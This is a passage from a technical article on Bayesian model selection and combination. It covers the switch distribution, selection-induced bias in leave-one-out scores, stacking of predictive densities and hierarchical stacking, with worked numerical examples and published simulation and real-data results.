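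LOO largely avoids this delay, because it scores each model on predictions made from all but one observation. The switch distribution avoids it by applying BMA to schedules for changing from one model to another. In its general form, there can be any number of models and changes. If schedule s assigns density q_s to the data and has prior probability π(s), then

$$p_{\mathrm{sw}}(y_{1:n}) = \sum_{s} \pi(s)\, q_s(y_{1:n}).$$

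The forecaster can use the posterior probabilities of the schedules to find which model is probably best at the current sample size, then select that model or average over all the models. Schedules that never switch reproduce BMA. If they have half the prior probability, the switch distribution's total log score is at most log 2 (0.69 nats) below BMA's for any data.

Van Erven and colleagues prove that selection by switching is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those required for Bayes factors. They also prove that it achieves the best possible worst-case rate for estimating a smooth density with histograms, a problem where no candidate model has to be true. A fixed rule that uses about n^(1/3) bins also achieves that rate, but it keeps adding bins as n grows even when the true density is flat. Their experiments and a related theorem suggest that BMA misses the rate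 by a factor of (log n)^(2/3), but they do not prove this.

They described the conflict between AIC and BIC as resolved, but their rates are for loss accumulated over the whole sequence, a weaker standard than the loss at each sample size. Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014) make a slightly weaker claim in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*. They show that, for two nested models from a standard class (exponential families), switching is consistent and its worst-case rate is within a factor of order log log n of the best possible. Yang's theorem still holds, but consistency worsens the rate by much less than a factor of log n. At a million observations, log log n is 2.6 and log n is 13.8.

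### Why the winner's score is too high

Selecting the highest of several noisy scores favours models whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose ten models are equally good and the LOO total of each has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The largest of ten standard normal draws is 1.54 on average, so the selected model looks about 4.6 nats better than it is. The overestimate would be 1.7 nats with two models and 7.5 with a hundred. It is smaller when the errors are positively correlated.

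McLatchie and Vehtari call this selection-induced bias and distinguish it from overfitting in selection, which is choosing a model that actually predicts worse than the best one available. In the ten-model case there is no overfitting, because all the models predict equally well. But the forecaster will overestimate how well the top-scoring model will predict, and Pseudo-BMA would give it about a hundred times the weight of a model with an average score.

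To judge whether a lead is real, they compare it with the lead that chance alone would produce. For K models that are no better than a baseline, they estimate the largest apparent advantage as

$$S^{(K)}\hat\sigma_K, \qquad S^{(K)} = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{2K}\right),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and σ̂_K measures the spread of the score differences above their median. With ten models and a spread of 3 nats, the threshold is 4.9, deliberately a little above the exact 4.6. If the best model's lead is smaller, they treat the candidates as equivalent and recommend averaging or stacking them, unless they are nested. The calculation needs no further model fits, whereas nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole selection inside each fold, can be prohibitively slow.

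One simulation used 100 observations to compare a model with no predictors to models with one predictor each, where only one predictor had any effect. With 100 candidate models, the selected model's LOO score was clearly too high until that effect reached about 0.3, on a scale where the outcome has variance one. The selected model was never much worse than the best available, so the bias affected the estimate of its accuracy far more than its actual accuracy.

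Repeated selection is more dangerous because the bias accumulates each time forward search adds the best-looking predictor. When a step's gain is below the threshold, McLatchie and Vehtari subtract 1.5 times the threshold from it. The choice between N(3,1) and N(θ,1) shows why subtracting the threshold once may not be enough. If the data come from N(3,1), the flexible model's LOO score is higher by about z²/2 − 1 nats. The error in its estimated mean improves its fit to the sample but will make it score z²/2 lower over the next n observations, so it will forecast worst in the samples where it looks best.

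The factor of 1.5 is a compromise based on a single published example of this negative correlation, and a factor of 2 fitted better in their own simulations. Those simulations had 100 predictors, of which 15 mattered. The correction identified the point where adding predictors stopped helping, but it understated the bias when there were only 100 observations. With more than about 400, the bias was negligible. On four real data sets, it sometimes corrected too little and in one case too much, but the models it selected predicted better than those with the highest LOO score.

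### How far to trust a difference in scores

With only two models, the usual check is to compare the difference in LOO scores with its standard error, which is √n times the standard deviation of the pointwise differences. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020) show in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* that this standard error is often too small. They simulated 2,000 data sets in each of many settings, with 16 to 1,024 observations per data set, and found the standard error unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that neither model allows for, or when there are fewer than about 100 observations.

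More data do not always bring the error in the LOO difference closer to a normal distribution. When the larger of two nested regressions has one useless predictor, the skewness of this error tends to −2^(3/2), about −2.8, rather than zero. The example above has the same limit, since the error there is approximately 1 − z² when we subtract the flexible model's score from the simple one's. The Bayesian bootstrap, which Pseudo-BMA+ relies on, did no better than the normal approximation in these experiments. When two models predict almost alike, though, choosing the wrong one makes the forecasts only slightly worse.

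Outliers are a more serious problem when selecting among wrong models. Cross-validation is the method statisticians recommend when no candidate is true, but a single extreme observation could bias its estimate of the difference between models in either direction. Sivula and colleagues therefore advise checking and improving the models before comparing them.

McLatchie and Vehtari consider it safe to select one of two models when their log scores differ by more than four nats. In their example, the standard error is 2, so a lead of four nats gives the leading model a 98% chance of being better. They say that four is not a hard threshold, and it can't be, because the standard error can be much larger. After 50 observations with a mean of 3.4, N(3,1) leads N(4,1) by 5 nats, with a standard error of about 7, so the chance that N(3,1) is better is only 76%.

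### One larger model

The strongest alternative to both selection and averaging is to use a continuous family that contains the candidates. N(3,1) and N(4,1) both belong to the family N(θ,1), which also contains N(3.4,1). With a flat prior on θ, the family's predictive distribution loses about 1/(2n) nats per forecast after n observations. At 50 observations that is 0.010, slightly less than the 0.011 lost by the best possible pool of the two candidates, and it keeps falling with more data while the pool's loss does not.

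Stacking fits each model separately and shares no information between the fits. For that reason, Yao and colleagues, who proposed stacking for Bayesian predictive distributions, would rather fit a "larger super-model that includes the separate models as special cases", perhaps with an informative prior to keep it stable. Two discussants, Belitser and Nurushev, asked about regressions with 15 possible predictors, which give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, subsets to average over. Yao and colleagues recommended using one regression with all the predictors and a prior under which most of them have little effect.

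One such prior is the regularised horseshoe. It gives each coefficient β_k a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance

$$\frac{c^2\tau^2\lambda_k^2}{c^2 + \tau^2\lambda_k^2}.$$

A small τ shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. Each λ_k has a long-tailed distribution, so a predictor with strong support in the data can avoid the shrinkage, and c² caps the variance. The analyst no longer has to decide whether to include each predictor.

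This gives up the simplicity that made selection attractive, but projection prediction can recover much of it. The analyst first fits the large model as a reference. For each draw of its parameters, the analyst finds the parameters that bring each smaller model's predictions closest to the reference model's in KL divergence. The analyst then keeps the smallest model that predicts nearly as well as the reference. Because the smaller models are fitted to the reference model's predictions instead of the noisy data, their relative scores vary less and selection-induced bias is much smaller. McLatchie and Vehtari recommend trying this before their own correction, and Sivula and colleagues recommend it over direct selection by cross-validation when there are many candidates.

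Yao and colleagues also tried a larger model, a mixture that estimates the weights and the candidates' parameters together. Their three candidates were regressions with one predictor each, and the samples had between 3 and 50 observations. The mixture took about 30 times as long as stacking or Pseudo-BMA+ and predicted worse in every setting. They did not test the obvious larger model, the regression on all three predictors that generated the data, so the result is evidence against fitting mixtures to small samples but not against larger models in general.

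Sometimes no suitable larger model is available. The candidates may be of different kinds, such as a physical simulation and a regression, with no natural family that contains both. A forecaster may also receive only predictive distributions from other institutions, without the data or code behind them. Even if a larger model is possible, it may take too long to design or compute, and projection is hard for some models, including those with Student-t errors and some spatial models. The forecaster must then either choose one of the candidate densities or find weights for them.

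## Stacking: choosing weights by held-out log score

Stacking scores the mixture of models as a whole and chooses the weights whose mixture would have predicted held-out data best. BMA and Pseudo-BMA score each model separately and convert the scores into weights, so their weights don't depend on whether two models do badly on the same observations or on different ones. This strongly affects stacking weights, because a second model improves the mixture most on observations that the first predicts badly.

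### From point forecasts to densities

David Wolpert proposed stacking in 1992 as a way to combine learning algorithms, and Leo Breiman applied it to regression in 1996. Let f_ik be model k's point prediction of observation i from a fit to the other n − 1 observations. The weights minimise the squared error of the combined prediction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k f_{ik}\Big)^2 .$$

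Breiman required the weights to be non-negative but not to sum to one. Le and Clarke (2017), in *A Bayes Interpretation of Stacking for M-Complete and M-Open Settings*, give an example where requiring a sum of one makes the prediction worse. The outcome depends on two orthogonal predictors, and each of two models uses one of them. The right prediction is the sum of the two models' predictions, but under the constraint each weight is one half, so the prediction is half the size it should be. Stacking densities requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one, because otherwise the weighted sum is not guaranteed to be a density.

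Squared error also depends only on the mixture's mean. In the example with eight candidates from N(1,1) to N(8,1), Yao and colleagues point out that all weights giving the same mean fit equally well. If the sample mean is 3.4, weights of 0.6 on N(3,1) and 0.4 on N(4,1) are optimal. Weights of about 0.66 on N(1,1) and 0.34 on N(8,1) are also optimal, but they produce two distant peaks and a density at 3.4 that is 24 times lower.

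Smyth and Wolpert, in *Stacked Density Estimation*, replaced squared error with the log density. They combined three kernel density estimates with three Gaussian mixtures on four real data sets. On all four, the stacked density had a higher average test score than even the single model that scored best on the test data.

Economists reached the same objective through forecasting. In *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, Mitchell and Hall (2005) proposed using KL divergence for all three tasks and applied it to forecasts of British inflation. In 2007 they proposed choosing the pool weights that maximise the log score on past data. In *Optimal Prediction Pools*, Geweke and Amisano (2009) then worked out how such weights behave.

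In 2013 Merlise Clyde and Edwin Iversen gave stacking a Bayesian rationale by treating the choice of weights as a decision problem, in which the best weights maximise the expected score for predicting the next observation. In the M-open setting they estimated that score by LOO, using point predictions and squared error. Yao and colleagues extended the approach to full predictive densities and gave a fast way to compute the held-out densities.

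### The objective and the procedure

Let p_ik = p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, M_k) be the LOO density that model k gives to observation i. The stacking weights are

$$\hat w = \arg\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,p_{ik}, \qquad w_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k=1 .$$

The logarithm is outside the inner sum. If it were inside, the objective would be a weighted average of the models' LOO scores, and maximizing it would put all the weight on the model with the highest score, which is single-model selection.

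The procedure has four steps:

1. Fit each of the K models to all n observations.
2. Compute the LOO density of every observation under every model, and enter the results in a table with n rows and K columns.
3. Find the weights that maximise the objective. This step uses nothing but the table.
4. Forecast with the mixture Σ ŵ_k p(ỹ | y, M_k), using the full-data fits from step 1.

Smyth and Wolpert filled their table by ten-fold cross-validation, and forecasters of time series usually fill it with one-step-ahead densities.

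Suppose the data are 2.4, 3.1, 3.6 and 4.5, and the candidates are N(3,1) and N(4,1), whose LOO densities are simply their ordinary densities:

| Observation | N(3,1) | N(4,1) | Stacked mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.263 |
| 3.1 | 0.397 | 0.266 | 0.355 |
| 3.6 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.344 |
| 4.5 | 0.130 | 0.352 | 0.200 |
| Total log score | −5.17 | −5.57 | −5.05 |

The best weights are 0.68 on N(3,1) and 0.32 on N(4,1). The mixture is second best in every row, but it has the best total because it avoids the two lowest densities, 0.111 and 0.130. Weights estimated from four observations are very unreliable.

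### Filling the table with one fit per model

With eight models and a thousand observations, exact LOO takes 8,000 fits. The one-fit method of Vehtari and colleagues, Pareto-smoothed importance sampling (PSIS), takes eight. If ω_i^s is the smoothed weight on posterior draw θˢ, the estimate is

$$p(y_i\mid y_{-i}, M)\ \approx\ \frac{\sum_{s}\omega_i^{s}\,p(y_i\mid\theta^{s}, M)}{\sum_{s}\omega_i^{s}} .$$

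Without smoothing, this estimate would be the harmonic mean of the densities p(yᵢ | θˢ, M), which is very sensitive to small values. The Pareto shape parameter k̂ measures how heavy the tail of the importance weights is. A Pareto tail with shape k has finite moments only of order below 1/k, so the weights have infinite variance once k reaches 0.5 and no finite mean once it reaches 1. Smoothing keeps the estimate usable up to the warning level of 0.7.

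For N(θ,1) with a flat prior, k is theoretically 1/n, which is harmless except in very small samples. High values of k come from observations that strongly influence the fit, such as outliers, and are common when a model has many parameters relative to the amount of data. Yao and colleagues found the approximation poor when there were fewer than five observations per parameter.

An example in the documentation of Stan, a program for fitting Bayesian models, uses models that predict how many kinds of tool each of ten island societies had. The largest model uses population, contact with other islands, and the interaction between the two. Two of its ten observations had k̂ above 0.7. Refitting the model twice, leaving out one of these observations each time, changed its LOO log score only from −40.9 to −41.1, so the high k̂ values were a false alarm in this case.

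### Finding the weights

Write mᵢ(w) = Σ w_k p_ik for the density the mixture gives to observation i. It is linear in the weights, the logarithm is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. The objective is therefore concave, and any local maximum is a global one. The second derivative makes this explicit. If we change the weights in a direction d, whose entries must sum to zero, the second derivative of the objective is

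$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{\sum_k d_k\,p_{ik}}{m_i(w)}\right)^{2}\ \le\ 0 .$$

It is zero only if the change leaves the mixture's density the same at every observation, as happens when weight moves between duplicate models. If every possible change in the weights alters the density at some observation, the best weights are unique. The search is fast even with a lot of data. Geweke and Amisano needed 0.22 seconds for six models and 7,324 days of stock returns.

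To find the condition that the best weights satisfy, suppose the forecaster takes a small share ε of the weight from the whole mixture and gives it to model k. The density at observation i becomes (1 − ε)mᵢ + εp_ik. The derivative of the objective at ε = 0 is a_k − 1, where

$$a_k = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{ik}}{m_i(w)} .$$

At the maximum, no such transfer can raise the score, so a_k is at most 1 for every model. The weighted average Σ w_k a_k always equals 1, because it is the average of mᵢ/mᵢ. A weighted average of numbers no greater than 1 can equal 1 only if every number with positive weight is exactly 1. So at the best weights,

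$$a_k\le 1\ \text{ for every } k, \qquad a_k = 1\ \text{ whenever } w_k>0 .$$

In the table of four observations, dividing either model's column by the mixture's column gives ratios that average 1.

Any weights that satisfy the condition are also optimal. If v is another set of weights, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i}\log\frac{m_i(v)}{m_i(w)}\ \le\ \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{m_i(v)}{m_i(w)}\Big)=\log\sum_k v_k a_k\ \le\ 0 .$$

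The first part of this argument holds for any w, so no mixture can beat the current one by more than the logarithm of the largest a_k. A forecaster can use this bound to decide when to stop searching.

A simple search multiplies each weight by its own a_k:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = w_k\,a_k = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{w_k\,p_{ik}}{m_i(w)} .$$

Models with a_k above 1 gain weight, those with a_k below 1 lose it, and the new weights still sum to one. This update is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm for mixtures, which Smyth and Wolpert used. By Bayes' theorem, the fraction inside the sum is the probability that observation i came from model k if each observation had been drawn from one of the models at random. The new weight is the average of these probabilities, whereas BMA applies Bayes' theorem once, to the whole data set.

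An EM step never lowers the score, but a model that starts with zero weight stays at zero, so all the starting weights must be positive. EM can also be slow. With unlimited data from N(3.4,1) and equal starting weights on N(3,1) and N(4,1), the first step raises the weight on N(3,1) only to 0.52. Each step closes about a sixth of the remaining gap to the optimal weight, and after ten steps the weight is 0.60.

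### Why a worse model can earn weight

Start with all the weight on model 1, so that the mixture is model 1. By the optimality condition, adding some of model 2 raises the score exactly when

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_{i2}}{p_{i1}} > 1 .$$

Selection by LOO uses the same two columns of the table but averages the logarithm of the ratio, which tests whether the geometric mean of the ratios exceeds 1. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, so a model with a better log score than model 1 always passes the stacking test. A model with a worse score can also pass if it gives some observations a much higher density than model 1 does, even though it gives most a lower one.

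The ratio of the N(4,1) density to the N(3,1) density at outcome y is e^(y − 3.5). When y comes from N(3.4,1), the geometric mean of this ratio is e^(−0.1), or 0.90, which is below 1, so N(4,1) is the worse model. But the ratio's arithmetic mean is e^0.4, or 1.49, which is above 1, so N(4,1) still belongs in the mixture. N(3,1) belongs in it too, because the arithmetic mean of the inverse ratio is e^0.6, or 1.82.

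Solving the optimality condition numerically gives weights of about 0.62 on N(3,1) and 0.38 on N(4,1). The mixture's KL divergence from the truth is 0.011 nats, compared with 0.080 for N(3,1) alone and 0.016 for the equal pool. Its mean is 3.38, slightly below the true 3.4, because the log score depends on the whole density. The other six candidates get no weight because their average ratios to this mixture are all below 1, at 0.86 for N(2,1), 0.84 for N(5,1) and lower for the rest.

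If the true distribution is N(μ,1), the two averages are e^(μ − 3) and e^(4 − μ). Both models get weight when μ is strictly between 3 and 4; otherwise the nearer one gets all of it. At μ = 3, where N(3,1) is true, the first average is 1. In general, if q is the true density, the expected value of p/q is the integral of p, which is 1 for any density p. Giving a true model all the weight therefore satisfies the optimality condition, and Geweke and Amisano prove that such a model's weight tends to 1.

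The candidate with the best log score always gets some weight when there are two candidates, but it may get none when there are three. In an example from Geweke and Amisano, model A gives each of two observations a density of 0.4. Model B gives them 0.1 and 1.0, and model C gives them 1.0 and 0.1. Model A has the best log score, −1.83 against −2.30 for each of the others. But an equal mixture of B and C gives both observations a density of 0.55. The ratio of A's density to the mixture's averages 0.4/0.55, or 0.73, which is below 1, so A is excluded.

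The same thing happened in their study of daily S&P 500 returns from 1976 to 2005. In GARCH models, today's volatility depends on recent volatility. A version with heavy-tailed shocks was the best of six models, beating the runner-up, a Markov mixture model, by 19 nats. But the best pool of two models excluded it and combined the Markov mixture with a different GARCH variant (EGARCH). That pool outscored the heavy-tailed GARCH model by 37 nats.

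Only three of the six models had positive weights in the optimal pool. The heavy-tailed GARCH model had the largest weight, followed by EGARCH and then the Markov mixture. Geweke and Amisano removed each of these three in turn and reoptimised the remaining weights. The log score fell by 16 nats without the GARCH model, 19 without EGARCH and 31 without the Markov mixture. They chose all these weights using data from the whole period, but the results still show that a model with a small weight can be the one whose removal lowers the score most. Yao advises against dropping models for having small weights.

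The tool-making example shows that stacking can give zero weight to the second-best model. The model with population and contact scored best. Adding the interaction lowered the score by 1.4 nats, and using population alone lowered it by 3.7. Pseudo-BMA gave the three models weights of 0.79, 0.19 and 0.02, following the order of their scores, while stacking gave them 0.80, 0 and 0.20. The estimated interaction was close to zero, so the model that included it made nearly the same predictions as the best one and added nothing to the mixture. The population-only model made different predictions. Ten observations are too few to tell whether its weight of 0.20 is reliable.

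### What happens with unlimited data

The weights maximise an average over the sample, but the forecaster wants the highest expected score on new data. The case for stacking therefore depends on the first converging to the second. Le and Clarke prove that it does for squared error, absolute error and the log score. For the log score, they show that for any fixed weights w,

$$\int \log\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p(\tilde y\mid y, M_k)\Big)\,p(\tilde y\mid y)\,d\tilde y\ -\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_k w_k\,p_{ik}\ \longrightarrow\ 0$$

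in mean square as n grows. They conclude that stacking weights are asymptotically the Bayes decision.

They assume that the observations are independent, that the number of parameters is fixed, and that the parameters and inputs lie in bounded, closed sets. The densities must also vary smoothly enough with the inputs and the outcome. The most demanding assumption is that each model's log predictive density at an outcome has a bound that holds whatever the earlier data were, and that this bound is not too large on average. The model N(θ,1) meets this condition if θ is restricted to a bounded interval, but not if θ can be any real number, because an extreme sample could then move the forecast arbitrarily far from the next outcome.

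The proof for squared error, in Le and Clarke's 2016 preprint of the same title, introduces a third quantity, the average loss of the full-data fits on the sample itself. Le and Clarke show that the expected loss converges to this average and that the effect of leaving out a single observation tends to zero.

Le and Clarke's result is weaker than it first looks because the density p(ỹ | y) in the integral is the predictive density they get by averaging over the candidate models and their parameters, not an arbitrary true density. Yao points out that if this average is the truth, the best weights are those of BMA. Le and Clarke intend the theorem for the M-complete setting, where a true model exists outside the list, but the formal statement takes its expectation under the list. They do not extend it to the M-open setting in Clarke's stricter sense, because without a true model, convergence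 of the average is not defined.

Geweke and Amisano's argument is better suited to the case of wrong models. The true process need not match any candidate, but they assume it is ergodic, meaning that averages over one long series converge to expected values. Each fixed pool's average log score then converges to its expected score. Given a further condition that rules out pools with identical predictions, the optimal weights converge to the unique set that minimises KL divergence from the truth. Since stacking can put all the weight on one model, the stacked mixture is at least as good in the limit as the best single model. For N(3,1) and N(4,1) and independent data, the argument needs only the law of large numbers. Neither result gives a rate of convergence, so the forecaster can't use either to work out how much data is enough.

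### Weights that vary with the inputs

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every forecast, even when different models are better for different inputs. Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*, give an example in which an input x is uniform between 0 and 1 and a binary outcome equals 1 with probability x. One model ignores x and always forecasts a probability of 0.5, while the other forecasts √x. The second model has the better expected log score, −0.58 against −0.69, but the first is better when x is between 0.25 and 0.67. A forecaster who knows x beforehand should be able to use this by varying the weights with x.

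In hierarchical stacking, each weight is therefore a function of the input, w_k(x). Suppose x divides the data into J groups. The weights in group j are

$$w_{jk}=\frac{\exp(\alpha_{jk})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(\alpha_{jl})},\qquad \alpha_{jK}=0,\qquad \alpha_{jk}\sim N(\mu_k,\sigma_k^2)\ \text{ for } k<K .$$

The exponentials keep the weights positive and make them sum to one within each group. The normal prior pulls each group towards a shared mean μ_k, and σ_k controls how far the groups can differ. At σ_k = 0 every group has the same weights, as in ordinary stacking. As σ_k grows without limit, each group's weights depend only on its own data. The method estimates μ_k and σ_k along with the other parameters, and the prior pulls small groups towards the mean more than large ones.

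For this they need a likelihood, and they use the stacking objective as one. The log posterior density is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x_i)\,p_{ik}\ +\ \log p(\alpha\mid\mu,\sigma)\ +\ \log p(\mu,\sigma)\ +\ \text{constant}.$$

Their justification is that the first term would be an ordinary log-likelihood for the weights if the forecaster had fitted the models to a separate data set. The LOO densities stand in for those separate fits. The maximum of this posterior is useless because the density becomes infinite when every σ_k is zero and the groups are identical, so they simulate from the posterior and forecast with the weights averaged over the draws.

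For continuous inputs, α_k becomes a sum of simple functions of x, or a smooth random function with a Gaussian process prior. The prior matters more here because, if α_k were flexible enough and not shrunk, the weight for each observation would go to the model that happened to give it the highest density.

The paper also has results on when stacking gains most. For each model, take the set of inputs and outcomes to which it gives a higher density than any other model does. Let ρ be the probability of the largest of these sets. Suppose the best model at each point leads all the others by at least L nats, except on a set of points with probability at most ε. Then, apart from terms that vanish when L is large and ε is small,

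$$\mathrm{elpd}_{\text{stacking}}-\max_k \mathrm{elpd}_k\ \ge\ L(1-\rho)(1-\varepsilon)-\log K .$$

The terms come from weighting each model by the probability that it is the best. The mixture's log density at any point is then at least the best model's log density plus the log of that model's weight, so on average the mixture scores at most log K below the best model at each point. A single model avoids this loss, but it falls at least L nats short of the best model at most of the points where another model is better, and points where another model is better make up at least 1 − ρ of the total. With two models that are each best half the time, by at least 5 nats, stacking gains at least 2.5 − 0.69, or about 1.8 nats per forecast, over either model alone.

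When the models are well separated in this sense, the probabilities of being best are also nearly optimal as weights. A model can then get zero weight only if it is rarely the best. N(3,1) and N(4,1) overlap too much for these results to be useful. Their log densities differ by less than one nat for 68% of outcomes, and the lower bound is negative for every choice of L. Even so, weighting them by their probabilities of being best, 0.54 and 0.46, would lose only 0.002 nats compared with the stacked weights.

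If the input alone determines which model is best, the forecaster can do better still by switching models according to the input, without hedging. Yao, Pirš and colleagues show that the additional gain is at least −log ρ_X, apart from small terms, where ρ_X is the largest share of inputs on which one model is best. For two models that are each best on half the inputs, this lower bound is 0.69 nats. The result assumes that the forecaster knows exactly which model is best for each input. In practice the forecaster has to learn this from the data, using a prior to limit overfitting.

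They tested hierarchical stacking on three problems. The first was a survey of 3,020 households in Bangladesh, in an area with arsenic in its drinking water. Five logistic regressions predicted whether a household was interested in switching to a neighbour's well. The first regression fitted poorly where arsenic levels were high, and hierarchical stacking gave it less weight there. Over 50 random splits into 2,000 training and 1,020 test households, hierarchical stacking had a better average log score than ordinary stacking, selection by LOO, or input-dependent weights without a prior. It was also the best calibrated, and it scored best when each method was judged only on the households it predicted worst.

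The weights without a prior were nearly all 0 or 1. Only 7% of respondents had a high-school education or more, and chance variation in this small group largely determined its weights. Forecasts made without a prior were the worst calibrated of all, although their average log score was better than that of selection. Omitting the prior was even more harmful with smaller training sets.

The second problem was a regression in which a Gaussian process model's posterior distribution had two peaks. Each peak gave an approximate fit, and the fit with the better overall score was more erratic at the edges of the data. Letting the weights vary with x improved on ordinary stacking and came close to exact Bayesian inference with the full model. It beat exact inference on inputs far from the centre, which is surprising because the authors regarded the full model as the true one. These results come from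 one data set with one simulated test.

The third problem was to forecast state polls a week ahead during the 2016 US presidential election, using eight models. Most were variants of one polling model, and the weights could vary by state. Hierarchical stacking had the best cumulative log score, followed by ordinary stacking, separate weights for each state, and selection. Its lead was largest early in the year. As polls accumulated, the eight models became more alike, and so did the results of combining them. Hierarchical stacking did about as well as ordinary stacking in states with few polls and better in states with more.

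## Measured performance of the three approaches

With unlimited data and no true model among the candidates, BMA forecasts as well as the best single candidate, and stacking forecasts at least as well. These results don't show how large the difference is in a sample of 20 or 200, or which method forecasts best when the candidates include a good model. Simulations help answer both questions because the analyst knows how the data were generated. Real data are a harder test, and the results there are much less one-sided.

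### Eight normal candidates

Yao and colleagues drew samples of 3 to 200 observations from N(3.4,1) and combined the candidates N(1,1) to N(8,1) by BMA, by stacking the densities, and by stacking the means under squared error. They scored each forecast on 200 new observations and averaged the results over 500 simulated data sets. Stacking the densities gave a higher log score than BMA except in extremely small samples. As the sample grows, the gap approaches 0.069 nats per observation, because BMA converges to N(3,1), the closest candidate, which loses 0.080 nats relative to the true distribution, while the best mixture loses 0.011.

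The comparison also covered squared error. BMA's point forecast tends to 3, which is 0.4 too low and adds 0.16 to the minimum mean squared error of 1. The mean of the stacked density tends to 3.38 and adds almost nothing. Stacking the means did about as well as stacking the densities, although only stacking the means optimises squared error directly.

This design suits stacking, because no candidate is true and the truth lies between two of them.

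### Fifteen regressions, with and without the true model

The second simulation has an M-open and an M-closed version. In both, the outcome depends on 15 independent predictors, each with variance 1, plus noise with variance 1. The coefficients are small, between 0.11 and 0.76, and together the predictors explain 80% of the outcome's variance. In the M-open version, each of the 15 candidates is a regression on one predictor. In the M-closed version, the candidates are nested. The first uses one predictor, the second uses two, and so on up to the last, which uses all 15 and is the true model.

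Yao and colleagues compared seven methods: stacking of densities, stacking of means, Pseudo-BMA, Pseudo-BMA+, BMA, selection of one model by LOO score, and selection of one model by marginal likelihood. They used sample sizes from 5 to 200, repeated each experiment 100 times, and scored the forecasts on 200 new observations.

With the one-variable models, stacking of densities had the best log score, even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+ beat Pseudo-BMA throughout. BMA did about as well as Pseudo-BMA and better than selecting one model, but its advantage over selection disappeared as the sample grew and BMA's weight concentrated on a single model.

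However, this experiment compares ways of combining very poor models. The strongest predictor explains only 12% of the variance, and even with an intercept, a regression on it would score 0.74 nats per forecast below the true model. The models as printed have no intercept, although every predictor has a mean of 5. If Yao and colleagues fitted them that way, the best candidate's errors have a standard deviation of about 6.6, compared with 2.2 for always forecasting the outcome's average. Tianjian Zhou, one of the discussants, pointed out that stacking scored better with the nested list, and concluded that a reasonably large class of models is still worth having.

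With the nested list and a large sample, every method except BMA and selection by marginal likelihood put all its weight on the true model. Yao and colleagues describe those two as much worse than the rest. Selection by LOO chose the true model, so a forecaster who kept only one model lost nothing in this case. Stacking was unstable in extremely small samples, where the approximation to the LOO densities is poor. Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide, also discussants, constructed a different regression in which stacking overfits 50 observations.

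### Why BMA missed a true model on its list

BMA should do well in the M-closed version, since one of the candidates generated the data. Yao and colleagues attribute its worse-than-expected performance to the priors on the coefficients. BMA is optimal on average over parameter values drawn from the prior, and they gave every coefficient the prior N(0,10). If 10 is the standard deviation, as in the notation of Stan, the software they used, the probability that 15 draws from this prior would all be as small as the true coefficients is less than 1 in 10¹⁸.

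We can work out what such a prior does to the last predictor, whose coefficient β is only 0.113. For a prior standard deviation τ, the average log Bayes factor in favour of including it is roughly

$$\tfrac12\left(1+n\beta^2\right)-\tfrac12\log\left(1+n\tau^2\right).$$

The first term is the improvement in fit and the second is the penalty for the wide prior. At n = 200 they are 1.8 and 5.0 nats, so BMA typically gives the true model about 1/24 of the weight it gives the model without the last predictor. The improvement in fit exceeds the penalty only above about 800 observations, so BMA would eventually put most of its weight on the true model, but not at the sample sizes in the experiment.

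This explains the weights better than it explains the scores. Leaving out the last predictor lowers the score by only about 0.006 nats per forecast, and the second-to-last, with a coefficient of 0.254, is already worth including at n = 200. By these figures, BMA should have been only slightly behind at that sample size. Christopher Franck's simulations with the same regressions support this, since making the Bayes factors less sensitive to the priors did not substantially improve prediction. The priors are clearly part of the problem, but a large gap at n = 200 would need further explanation. Yao and colleagues plot the scores but do not tabulate them, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

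### What stacking should have to beat

In the published discussion, Haakon Bakka and six co-authors objected that these comparisons are unfair. They said it was no surprise that stacking predicts better, because it is "conveniently constructed to improve prediction accuracy", while BMA weights reflect how well a model fits the data. They thought it more reasonable to compare the stacked forecast with each of its component models. Bertrand Clarke similarly questioned using the log score both to choose the weights and to judge the result.

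Stacking sometimes has a worse log score than its competitors on real data, even though it optimises that score, because its weights are fitted to one set of observations and evaluated on another. BMA's weights also depend on log scores, since the log marginal likelihood is a sum of them. In the example with eight normal candidates, stacking also had the lowest squared error, which it had not optimised.

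Bayesian model averaging (BMA) often puts all its weight on one model. A method that outperforms BMA has then outperformed only that model, and another candidate model may have done better than both the method and BMA.

The comparison Bakka and co-authors asked for can measure stacking against either of two candidates. The first is the one that looked best before the test, which a forecaster could have used. The regression simulations made this comparison by including selection by LOO. The second is the one that turned out best on the test data. This is a tougher standard, since nobody could have known which candidate to pick, but it shows how accurate a single candidate from the list could have been.

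Bakka and co-authors also gave an example from their own work on fish larvae, where a few observations largely determined which model had the best LOO score. After bootstrapping the score differences, they could tell that the one non-spatial model was poor but could not rank the five spatial ones. They wrote that stacking would give those five "highly arbitrary weights". This is a good reason not to read the weights as a ranking, but it doesn't show that the stacked forecast would be bad. When models predict about equally well, the score may hardly depend on how the weight is divided among them.

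### Stock returns

The stacking paper reports coefficients and weights but no held-out scores for its two real-data examples, on US Senate elections and wells in Bangladesh, so evidence of predictive performance has to come from elsewhere.

In Geweke and Amisano's study of S&P 500 returns, the best two-model pool outscored the best single model by 37 nats over 7,324 trading days. That is an average of 0.005 nats a day, or a density about half a percent higher, an advantage so small that detecting it takes decades of daily data.

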